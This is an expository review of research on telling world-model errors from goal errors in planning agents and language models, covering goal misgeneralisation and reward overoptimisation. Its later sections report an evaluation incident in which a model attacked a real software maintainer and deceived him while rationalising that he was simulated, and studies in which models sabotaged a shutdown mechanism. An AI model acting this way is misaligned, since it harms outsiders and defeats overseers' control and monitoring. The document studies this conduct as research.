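In these experiments, researchers had to infer which part was at fault. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) introduced the fault themselves, by adding random noise to each predicted step of a world model that otherwise follows the true rules. Their agent moves on an 8-by-8 grid, where it must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, including six that matter, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six that don't, such as a colour and the position of a distracting object. The planner tries every action sequence up to its depth, then scores the predicted states with the exact reward and an exact table of values. Without noise, the agent succeeds 97% of the time, so any additional failures when noise is added must come from the noise.

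Noise in the relevant numbers did more harm the deeper the planner searched, while noise in the irrelevant ones did none at depths of 1, 2 or 4. The planner rounds each position to the nearest cell, so an error matters only if it moves the position into a different cell. At the highest noise level, each step adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.35 cells. Ignoring walls, a coordinate has about a 15% chance of landing in the wrong cell after one step. After four steps, the standard deviation has doubled to 0.7 cells and the chance is about 48%.

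Greater depth also gave the planner more plans to choose from, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the accumulation of noise. A search of depth 1 didn't rule out world-model error either, because the planner still looked up the value of a predicted next state.

World-model error should make performance decline as search gets deeper, but such a decline doesn't by itself show that the world model is wrong. A wrong goal can also cause it, as with the maze agent that values the pit, and so can too few rollouts, as in Jiang and colleagues' tests of tree search.

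Wang and colleagues also compared models with nearly equal total prediction error. The noise affected only irrelevant numbers in one model (total error 0.151) and mostly relevant numbers in another (0.152). With a search depth of 4, the agent using the first model succeeded 97% of the time, and the agent using the second succeeded 37% of the time. Across 48 models with different mixtures of noise, success had a rank correlation of −0.32 with total error and −0.98 with error in the relevant numbers.

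A world model is usually trained to predict recorded data accurately, but the planner uses it to get reward, and a model can become better at the first while becoming worse for the second. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem objective mismatch. Here the term refers to a world model whose errors mislead the planner, although the name suggests a wrong goal.

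Lambert and colleagues altered a world model for a pole-balancing task to make the planner do badly while keeping the model's predictions accurate on held-out data. They changed only the last layer of the network, about 1% of its parameters. The average reward fell from 176 to 98, although the model assigned slightly higher probability to the recorded outcomes than before. The reward function was known and didn't change, so the altered world model caused the entire drop in reward.

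Chen points out that authors also use "objective mismatch" when a planner improves its score and then fails the task. Used this way, the term doesn't specify which part is wrong.

Measuring only the relevant errors doesn't fully solve the problem, because the average error can be small even when the error on a rare event is large. Wang and colleagues trained one network on random movements, in which the agent seldom picked up the key. The network's average errors were small, but when the agent did pick up the key, the network predicted a value of 0.19 for carrying it. The true value was 1, and the door needed at least 0.5 to open. The network therefore predicted that every plan through the door would fail, and the agent never reached the goal.

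### Choosing among texts with a reward model

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a question and returns the one that a learned reward model scores highest. Changing n changes only the width of the search. The reward model scores the same text that the user receives, so the method does not rely on a world model's predictions, which could be wrong. If the quality of the chosen answer falls as n grows, the scores must be wrong.

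The standard early study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models on its labels. The gold score of the chosen answer follows the formula

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model and d measures how far selection has shifted the answers away from the language model's usual ones. For best-of-n sampling, d is the square root of log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score rises until d reaches α/(2β) and then falls. It can take a great many answers to get there, since going from 10 to 1,000 only raises d from about 1.2 to 2.4. Larger language models gave better answers overall and gained less from selection, but their learned and gold scores drifted apart by about the same amount.

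*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall in the accuracy of best-of-n sampling on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with verifiable answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists this pattern and three others. As selection gets stronger, the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, dip and then rise, or fall from the start.

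*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains when each shape occurs. Best-of-n sampling succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w for incorrect ones. Going from one answer to two improves accuracy if μ_c is greater than μ_w. When n is very large, only the extreme scores matter, and the highest comes from the group with the larger standard deviation.

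Accuracy therefore rises and then falls when correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more. The highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If the means differ by 2 and the standard deviations by 1, n* is about 7, but it rises to about 3,000 if the standard deviations differ by only 0.5. A researcher who stopped at 100 answers could therefore see a clear decline with one reward model and none with another, although both would eventually fail.

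Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 pairings of a language model with a mathematics or programming problem, using 10,000 answers for each pairing. Correct answers had higher average scores, and the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. As n grew, accuracy kept improving in some settings but levelled off or fell in others.

The derivation also applies to a robot's plans, if "correct" means that a plan works and the score is its imagined return. A world model that makes larger errors on failing plans can then make real success rise and fall just as a wrong reward model does. Search sweeps have produced the same shapes with learned and with exact predictions:

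| Real performance as search grows | Learned world model | No prediction errors |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | MuZero in Go | Ms. Pacman with the simulator |
| Rises, then falls | Minipacman, with a decline from 125 simulations | Minipacman with the simulator, with a decline from 3,125; GSM8K answers chosen by a reward model |
| Falls from the start | Breadth-first search in the learned model | Breadth-first search in the simulator |

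The shape of the curve therefore doesn't identify the source of the error. The position of the peak doesn't either, because n* depends on how the scores of good and bad candidates differ, regardless of the cause. The Minipacman experiment is informative because the decline moved when the researchers replaced the learned model but kept the same value estimates.

The decline can also be avoided without knowing its cause. Yano and colleagues fitted two normal distributions to the scores of the answers generated so far, treated the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stopped sampling once the number of answers passed the estimated n*. On problems where accuracy would have fallen, this gave better answers than using the full budget, and with fewer samples. A planner could in principle apply the same rule to imagined returns, but its success would not show whether the world model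 or the learned goal had been wrong.

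## Changing the task or the environment

A search sweep keeps the task and the environment the same. Changing one of them can separate the two errors, as in the maze tests. A planner can reuse its world model for a new task, so if the model is wrong, the same wrong predictions should spoil plans for the new goal. It can also carry its learned goal into a new environment, where it should pursue the same wrong outcomes if that goal is wrong.

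Suppose two robot arms each topple a cup with a fast push. One wrongly predicts that the cup will stay upright, and the other has a learned goal that accepts toppled cups. The experimenter replaces both learned goals with an exact rule that rewards moving an upright cup to the far edge of the table. The robot with the wrong world model still topples the cup, while the other switches to slow pushes. The experimenter then restores the original goals and lets both robots practise on a rubber mat until they predict its effects accurately, because new prediction errors could also cause them to topple cups. After this practice, only the robot with the wrong goal topples cups.

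The test can miss an error that matters for only one task. If the new task allows only slow pushes, it won't reveal a wrong prediction about fast ones. The wrong colours in Wang, Fan and Huang's grid world were harmless there, but they would matter in a task that depended on colour. Success on a new task therefore rules out the suspected error in the world model only if the planner's choices in that task depend on the suspect prediction.

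A goal error can also persist when the task changes. Many of the planners in the replacement experiments score a plan by its latent distance from an image of the goal. A new image doesn't change the distance formula, so a fault in the formula would recur with every image, just as a world-model error would. To tell the two errors apart, the experimenter has to replace the whole scoring function.

### Changing a reward or the path to it

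Psychologists make similar changes in revaluation tests, which they use to study how people and animals make decisions. In one experiment, 58 people played games with two starting pictures. Each start led to a middle picture and then to a final picture with a reward, and the players learned which start led to the larger reward. The experimenters then changed each game in one of two ways and showed the players only the middle and final pictures. In some games they swapped the rewards of the final pictures, and in others they swapped which final picture each middle picture led to. Either change made the other start lead to the larger reward. The players then rated the two starts again, without having seen them since the change.

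A learner that stores only a value for each start would not adapt to either change, because it never revisits the starts. A planner that works through the sequence one step at a time would adapt equally well to both. Between these lies the successor representation, which stores how often the learner expects to visit each later state. If M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ after starting in s, with later visits discounted, and R(s′) is the reward there, the value of s is

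V(s) = the sum over s′ of M(s, s′)R(s′).

Suppose start A leads to an ending worth 10 and start B to an ending worth 1. When the endings swap rewards, the learner updates R and immediately values A at 1 and B at 10. When the links between starts and endings change instead, M still connects A to the ending worth 10, so the learner keeps choosing A.

People adapted to both changes, but their preferences shifted more after a change in rewards, and they answered more slowly after a change in links. These results fit a mixture of step-by-step planning and stored expectations, but they would also fit a planner that learns new rewards faster than new links. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, a later study of human revaluation, simulated such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for links.

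A second experiment tested this alternative by having people choose routes through the rooms of a castle. In one condition, a large new reward changed which action was best in a middle room, but every door still led to the same place. A learner with a successor representation fails here because its stored expectations assume the old choice in that room. People changed their first move less often in this condition than after a simple swap of rewards, and about as often as after a change in where the doors led. Slow learning of the links between rooms can't explain this, because those links had not changed.

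Comparing an artificial agent's responses to the two changes helps diagnose its failures. An agent that adapts to new rewards but keeps taking an outdated path probably has stale predictions. An agent that adapts to neither change may be relying on stored values, in which case its failure is weak evidence of whether its goal or its world model is wrong.

### The LoCA tests

In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea for artificial agents. Their Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test has two end states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides of the environment. In the first task, the reward is 4 for reaching T1 and 2 for reaching T2, so from most places the best policy heads for T1. The second task keeps the same transitions and lowers only T1's reward, to 1, so from most places the agent should head for T2.

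The agent first learns the original task everywhere. It then trains on the new task, but starts each episode close to T1, behind a one-way passage, so it sees only the new reward. Finally, it trains on the new task from everywhere. An agent that plans with an accurate world model should head for T2 as soon as this phase begins. The LoCA regret measures how much further training the agent needs to do this. It adds up the training steps between evaluations, weighting each interval by the share of test episodes in which the agent fails to reach T2 in time.

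On a small grid, a planner that recomputed every value from a learned one-step model had a regret of zero. This held even when the researchers made it learn ten times more slowly or added irrelevant features to the state. Sarsa, a method that learns action values without a world model, had a regret of 14,920 steps. Having a world model was not enough, though, as a comparison of models that predict different numbers of steps ahead shows:

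| Steps predicted at once | Regret when learning the new task from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| 2 | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| 5 | 34,510 | 34,770 |

Predicting several steps at once helped the agent learn a single task faster, but made it much slower to adapt to the change. Such a prediction depends on the agent's actions during those steps, and the agent learned it while heading for T1. MuZero had a similar weakness on a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill. Its best LoCA regret was 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa and zero for an ideal planner.

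In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test. They measured the average return from all over the environment while the agent was still confined to the area around T1, and checked only whether it was close to the best possible. On a grid, three methods with learned models did equally well on the first task, but only one adapted. The other two mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. Sarsa scored higher than those two because it kept going to T1 for 1 point, so a higher return after a change does not always mean better adaptation.

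PlaNet and DreamerV2 also failed to adapt when tested on a version of the Reacher arm task that uses camera images. Wan and colleagues mapped the reward that DreamerV2 predicted at each position. When DreamerV2 kept its old recordings, it continued to overestimate the reward at T1, because many of them came from the first task. When the researchers cleared the old recordings, it predicted the reward at T1 correctly but forgot the rewards elsewhere. Wan and colleagues describe both as failures of the environment model, which in their usage includes the reward. If the goal is treated as separate from the world model, these are goal errors. The maps don't rule out transition errors, since DreamerV2 may have forgotten transitions as well as rewards.

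They identified two further causes of failure on the grid. One method updated the value of only the current state, so what it learned about T1 never changed the values elsewhere on the grid. The other used two-step predictions that depended on its old behaviour. An agent can therefore fail a LoCA test because of its learned goal, its value estimates or its world model, and finding out which requires examining the agent's internals.

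Later work used the LoCA test to develop remedies. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave different parts of the environment separate models, so that learning about one part did not overwrite what the system had learned about another. With this change, versions of Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer adapted effectively. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) warns against treating LoCA as a general benchmark, because it tests only whether an agent can apply new information to places it has not recently visited, and not other abilities such as exploration.

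### The agent that ran past the coin

When an agent trained on a single task fails in a new environment, it is harder to say what it learned than in the LoCA tests, where the experimenter knows what changed. The best-known example is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives 10 points and nothing else gives any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

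When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may be small because the standard agent was only better at avoiding monsters and lava, in which case it mostly picked up coins by accident.

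Langosco and colleagues describe this as the wrong goal: the agent learned to move right instead of to get the coin. But the same run could come from a false belief about where reward lies. Perhaps the agent's goal is the coin and it expects to find one at the end of every level. Or perhaps its goal is points and it expects the end itself to give them. These three explanations predict different behaviour in further trials, provided the agent can learn from experience without changing its goal:

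| Trial | Goal is the right-hand end | Goal is the coin, expected at the end | Goal is points, expected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| Coin in plain view beside the path | Runs past it | Takes it | Runs past it |
| Several visits to an end with no coin and no points | Keeps going there | Searches elsewhere | Searches elsewhere |

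The agent runs past coins, which counts against the explanation that it seeks the coin, unless it fails to recognise a coin away from the wall. The last trial would separate the other two explanations, but it wouldn't work on this agent. The agent's network has no memory of earlier frames, so it can learn that the end gives no points only through further training, and training on reward could change its goal as easily as its beliefs.

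Training on more varied levels can prevent the failure, but this evidence is ambiguous too, because either a better goal or a better belief could explain the improvement. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level went on to find coins anywhere.

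Langosco and colleagues also examined the two parts of the trained agent, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic is trained to predict future reward, so it wrongly predicts where reward lies. But this error doesn't explain why the agent runs. When the researchers let the character pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. An actor following the critic should have stopped there or turned back, but this one ran on through the wall in all 114 cases.

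A related experiment shows how both kinds of error can appear together. The agent earned points by opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in testing. In testing, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It may have had a goal of collecting keys, or it may have expected more chests to appear. Sometimes it also spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory display. Expecting more chests would not explain that behavior, which seems to combine a goal of collecting keys with a wrong prediction about which keys the agent can reach.

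The paper's formal definition of goal misgeneralisation also cannot reliably distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong world model. It depends on whether some reward function explains the agent's path better than an arbitrary policy does. On a small grid, this test correctly separated an agent heading for the wrong square from one that had memorised a route and got lost. But an agent that wrongly believed its target was still on the old square would take the same path as an agent whose goal was that square, so the definition would count it as having the wrong goal.

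### Recovering a world model from choices

The CoinRun agent has one fixed task. If an experimenter can give an agent any goal, its choices can reveal the transition probabilities in its world model, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show in *General agents contain world models*. Suppose the question is how likely a fast push is to leave the cup upright, and the agent's world model puts the probability at 0.7. The experimenter offers a goal that the robot can satisfy in either of two ways:

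- Press the left button, then make ten fast pushes of which at most k leave the cup upright.
- Press the right button, then make ten fast pushes of which more than k leave the cup upright.

The robot puts the cup back after each of the 10 pushes. Its first action shows which alternative it is pursuing, and a good planner pursues the likelier one. When k is 6, the chance of at most 6 upright cups is 35% under the robot's world model, so the robot presses the right button. When k is 7, the chance of at most 7 is 62%, so it presses the left button. The change from right to left shows that the median number of upright cups under the model is 7 out of 10, which gives an estimate of 0.7 for the chance that a push leaves the cup upright. More pushes give a finer estimate, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole world model.

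Richens and colleagues don't require perfect planning. Suppose that, on all goals with up to n successive sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If p is the true probability of an outcome, the error in the estimate is then at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 for n = 101 and 0.007 for n = 10,001. The proof assumes a finite, fully observed environment in which every state is reachable from every other and the probabilities never change. The agent must choose its actions without randomness and pursue goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that goals about only the immediate result of one action reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal.

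An agent that succeeds nearly as often as possible must have nearly correct predictions, so the procedure recovers the true environment. A failing agent may not meet this assumption about success, which makes diagnosis difficult. Richens and colleagues therefore give a variant that assumes only that the agent plans well according to its own world model. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is correct. If the robot switches at k = 9, the chance of an upright cup in its model is about 0.9, and comparing this with the real rate of 0.7 shows that the model is wrong.

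This only works if the robot pursues the goal the experimenter set. Suppose a robot predicts perfectly but values a toppled cup on the mark as much as an upright one. If 70% of fast pushes leave the cup upright and another 20% leave it toppled on the mark, this robot also switches at k = 9, so the experimenter can't tell its goal error from a world-model error.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. As the agents learned to achieve longer goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell at about the rate the theorem gives for agents that meet the assumption.

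Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below ½. Above that limit, an agent could press each button half the time and reveal nothing. The extension also covers agents that can't fully observe the environment, which is less surprising than it sounds because the goals refer to the true states and set no time limit. After its first action, the agent can satisfy them as well as possible by moving at random, sometimes without being able to tell that it has succeeded.

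Cifuentes also found a simpler set of goals for agents that don't choose at random. Each goal offers a choice between a run of r upright cups and a run of s cups that don't stay upright. If the robot prefers three upright cups in a row to a single failure, then p³ is at least 1 − p, so p is at least 0.68. If it also prefers a single failure to four upright cups in a row, then p is at most 0.72, so the two choices place p within a range of 0.04. With longer runs, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

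### Inferring beliefs and goals together

People rarely answer thousands of artificial questions, and many agents can't be given arbitrary goals. The alternative is to infer beliefs from ordinary behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) fitted a reward function and a transition function to observed behaviour at the same time. On a synthetic problem and a transfer task, this gave more accurate estimates and needed less data.

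Fitting the reward and the transition model together does not remove the ambiguity between them. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the program makes an observed action look like a good choice by raising the action's reward and also changing the predicted transitions so that the action leads to better states. The fit therefore needs a further constraint.

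Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, supply that constraint by first observing people perform tasks with known rewards. Like Cao and colleagues, they assume that actions with a higher score Q are exponentially more likely, but in their model Q depends on the person's beliefs about the dynamics. Each task has its own rewards and therefore its own Q, but all the tasks share one transition function. They fit the transition function that makes the observed actions most probable while keeping every Q consistent with it.

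Watching a person do one known task is not enough to identify their beliefs about what their actions do. If the person always steers towards the same target, every action fits the belief that all actions lead straight to that target. A second target rules out this explanation, because the same action in the same place can't lead with certainty to both. Each further task adds evidence about the person's beliefs without adding unknown rewards. Reddy and colleagues note that their method could in principle work with unknown rewards too, but in practice this usually made the correct beliefs too hard to learn.

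They also tried restricting the possible beliefs, so that a person may be wrong about which action produces which effect but can expect only effects that some action really has. In simulations, both the extra tasks and this restriction made the recovered beliefs more accurate.

Once the program has the beliefs, it can hold them fixed and infer an unknown goal. In a simulated grid world, a standard method learned the wrong rewards from a misguided user when it assumed the user's beliefs were correct, but learned accurate rewards when it used the recovered beliefs. Reddy and colleagues also tested the approach with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The recovered beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. A program could then help by working out what effect a player expected from a command and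 choosing the command that would produce it.

The same order would work for a robot that topples cups. An experimenter could first use several tasks with exact scoring rules to learn what the robot predicts about fast pushes, then infer which goal explains its behaviour on the original task. The answer again depends on the world model staying fixed and on the robot planning roughly as the method assumes. If the robot plans differently, the method will attribute a weakness in its search to a false belief, and that error will carry over into the inferred goal.

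## Networks and language models without a separate world model and goal

Many agents use a single network to turn observations directly into actions, so they have no known planning procedure and no separate world model to replace with a simulator. The same parameters may predict outcomes, score them and choose between them. Language models that act as agents raise the same difficulty.

Researchers therefore look for substitutes. They can read predictions or plans from the network's internal activity, edit that activity to see whether behaviour changes, or change the system's input to alter what it takes to be true.

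Reading a network's activity usually starts with a probe, a simple formula that recovers some fact from that activity. Suppose a single network controls the robot arm, and a probe recovers whether the cup will stay upright. If the probe reads "upright" before a push that topples the cup, the network may have mispredicted. If it reads "toppled" and the network pushes anyway, the goal is more likely at fault. Neither reading is enough by itself, because the probe may be inaccurate and the network may not use the information it carries. The probe therefore first has to work on ordinary pushes, as Vakalis required in the test of latent world models. To check whether the network uses the information, researchers can edit the activity so that the probe reads "toppled". If the network then switches to a slow push, the information affects its choice.

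### Plans inside Sokoban networks

Sokoban suits this work because many of its moves are irreversible, such as pushing a box into a corner, so a player has to look ahead. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a recurrent network, which carries internal activity over from one step to the next. They found a representation of the network's plan that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead and causally affected them. The plan became longer and better over the first few steps of a level. Training had also encouraged the network to pace in cycles at the start of a level, which gave it extra time to compute.

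An agent called DRC also learned to plan, although its training included no world model. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to find planning concepts in the agent's activity and followed how its plans formed. They edited this activity and confirmed that the plans influenced what the agent did. The plans emerged in training together with the ability to benefit from extra computation. The agent's planning resembled a search from both ends of the problem at once.

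Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how a Sokoban network plans. The network's activity consists of channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the puzzle. Some channels stand for a direction. A high number at a square in the "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Small sets of weights, called kernels, carry activity from one square to its neighbours. If the plan pushes a box right, a kernel extends the plan to the next square on the right, because that is where the box will be. The network extends plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the target squares, and negative numbers mark obstacles.

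These kernels therefore hold part of a learned transition function, although the network was not trained to predict the next state. This makes a replacement experiment possible. If a box ends up on bare floor beside its target, a faulty kernel might have extended the plan by two squares for a push that moves the box only one, or the backward half of the plan might have started from the wrong square. An experimenter could repair the kernel, leave the starting squares unchanged and see whether the failure disappears. Repairing the starting squares would be harder to interpret, because the network might start from a wrong square either because it assigns value to that square or because it misclassifies it as a target.

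None of the three Sokoban studies separated a goal error from a prediction error. They examined how the networks plan, and a plan shows the next push but not the reason for it. A network that plans to push a box into a corner may wrongly predict that it can get the box out again, or it may have learned to value boxes in corners.

### Moving the target of a maze network

An earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), changed a network's target by editing its internal activity. The network had learned to find cheese in mazes, and some of its channels track where the cheese is. Replacing the activity in those channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere could redirect the network, but the control was incomplete. When the new activity came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the network usually headed for the top right, where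 the cheese had been during training.

The edited network's behaviour is consistent with a new goal, but also with a network that still seeks cheese and has a false belief about where the cheese is. The second description fits the channels better, since they normally track the cheese's position. The pull towards the top right is ambiguous in the same way as the CoinRun agent's run to the end of the level. The network may have learned to value that corner, or to expect cheese there.

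Moving the target therefore doesn't separate a goal error from a prediction error either. Separating them would require a second edit, one that changes how strongly the network steers toward cheese without changing where it locates the cheese, and a comparison of how the two edits affect the same failure.

### Telling a model that its target is real

With a language model, researchers can try to change a belief by writing the relevant fact into the model's input, without having to find the right channel. The most detailed test of this kind followed an incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was evaluating how well models could hack. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and deceived the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the evaluation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment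 failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The UK AISI test of Claude Mythos 5 ran with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

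During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated parts of the exercise. If the attack resulted from this wrong belief about the world, we would expect the model to stop once it learned that the people were real. If it would have continued even then, its goal gave too little weight to avoiding harm to strangers.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated replay. When a task grows too long for a model's input, the software replaces the record with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step of the attack and removed misleading words such as "personas". They then made as many as 16 clarifying edits, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the model was on the live internet.

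They tested nine versions, with 0 to 16 clarifications in steps of two, and let the model resume the task 25 times from each. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions for up to 50 turns. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked whether continuing would harm a real person and whether continuing was within the rules.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its rate of attack did not change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued to attack or prepare to attack in all 25 runs. This rules out a large effect but not a small one, since a true rate of 90% would still produce the same result about 7% of the time. When the researchers added a section that told the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

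The model could state the correct consequence and attacked anyway, which looks like a goal error. But it gave those answers outside the task, so they may not match what it took to be true while attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore repeated their questions after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 more often answered that the maintainer was simulated. The table compares its behaviour with what three explanations predict.

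| Test | False belief, but harm matters | True belief, but harm doesn't matter | Belief shifts to suit the task | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary shows that the target is real | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continued |
| Question before resuming: would this harm a real person? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly yes |
| Question repeated during the attack: is the target real? | No attack to test | Yes | Increasingly no | Increasingly no |

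The third explanation, which Järviniemi and colleagues call motivated reasoning, fits best. New evidence doesn't explain the shift. They asked another model to judge what Mythos 5 had observed during these 25 runs. It judged that the observations counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and supported a link in only one.

Mythos 5's justifications also favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported that conclusion. In 90% of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 pointed out that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It gave more of these invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is probably not the cause.

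This makes the diagnosis harder, because the tests on planners assume a world model that stays the same whatever the goal. If a network's predictions shift towards whatever lets it finish its task, a goal error can produce a world-model error. Giving the model the correct fact then helps only until it reasons its way back to the false conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may favour conclusions that are useful for completing tasks, whether or not the evidence supports them. They call their evidence indirect because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model.

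Researchers can also cause a model's false belief. In separate incidents that Anthropic described in September 2026, testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's analysis of those incidents also found that Mythos 5's reasoning leaned towards treating its targets as simulated. They add that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed the behaviour in one incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

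Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm a real person. The seventh, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

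In a larger evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to carry the attack through to its last stage in 60% of runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-5.5's stated reasons for stopping were mostly practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's were mostly that the attack was harmful or outside the task. These reasons matter as well as the actions, because GPT-5.5 might well go further if the obstacles disappeared.

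### Clearer instructions and shutdown

In the AISI replay, an instruction had a large effect and facts had none. Instructions were also decisive in an earlier dispute about whether models resist shutdown. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, by Palisade Research, reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Each model was working through maths problems when a message warned that asking for the next one would shut down its machine. o3 may have valued its own survival, or it may have taken finishing the problems to be its main instruction.

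In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind examined these explanations by running several versions of a similar task 1,000 times each with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the warning.

| Version of the task | Complied |
|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions tell the model to allow shutdown | 84% |
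| Instructions put shutdown above everything else | 100% |
| Same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

The 7% figure exaggerates the resistance, because the strict count treats saving answers or submitting them early as non-compliance. Still, resistance disappeared when shutdown no longer conflicted with the task, and also when the instructions specified whether shutdown or the task took priority. With the clarified instructions, o3 and the smaller related model o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs per version.

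The version with wiping and replacement comes closest to a pure belief test, because it raised the stakes of shutdown without changing its priority. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted more, and Gemini did not, although it may not have believed the threat. The clarified instruction, by contrast, changes the goal that the user sets. It could work on a model that wanted to follow the user's wishes but had misread them, or on one with a mild preference for survival that yields to explicit orders. The DeepMind researchers accept that their results do not rule out such a preference.

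Some of the resistance may have come from another false belief. When the instructions told Gemini to allow shutdown without ranking this above the maths, it failed to comply in 16% of runs. In 89% of those failures, Gemini considered in its written reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. A clearer instruction could have removed both this suspicion and the conflict between tasks, so its success doesn't show which of them led to the resistance.

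The behaviour could still be harmful even if unclear instructions explain it. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its work has correctly predicted that shutdown would stop it from finishing. The same reasoning could lead a model with almost any other goal to avoid shutdown, and an instruction that prevents this in one setting may not do so in another.

Later results show that the wording matters a great deal. Palisade also tried clearer instructions, but they did not eliminate resistance. When the DeepMind researchers tested Palisade's wording, it worked less well than their own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message.

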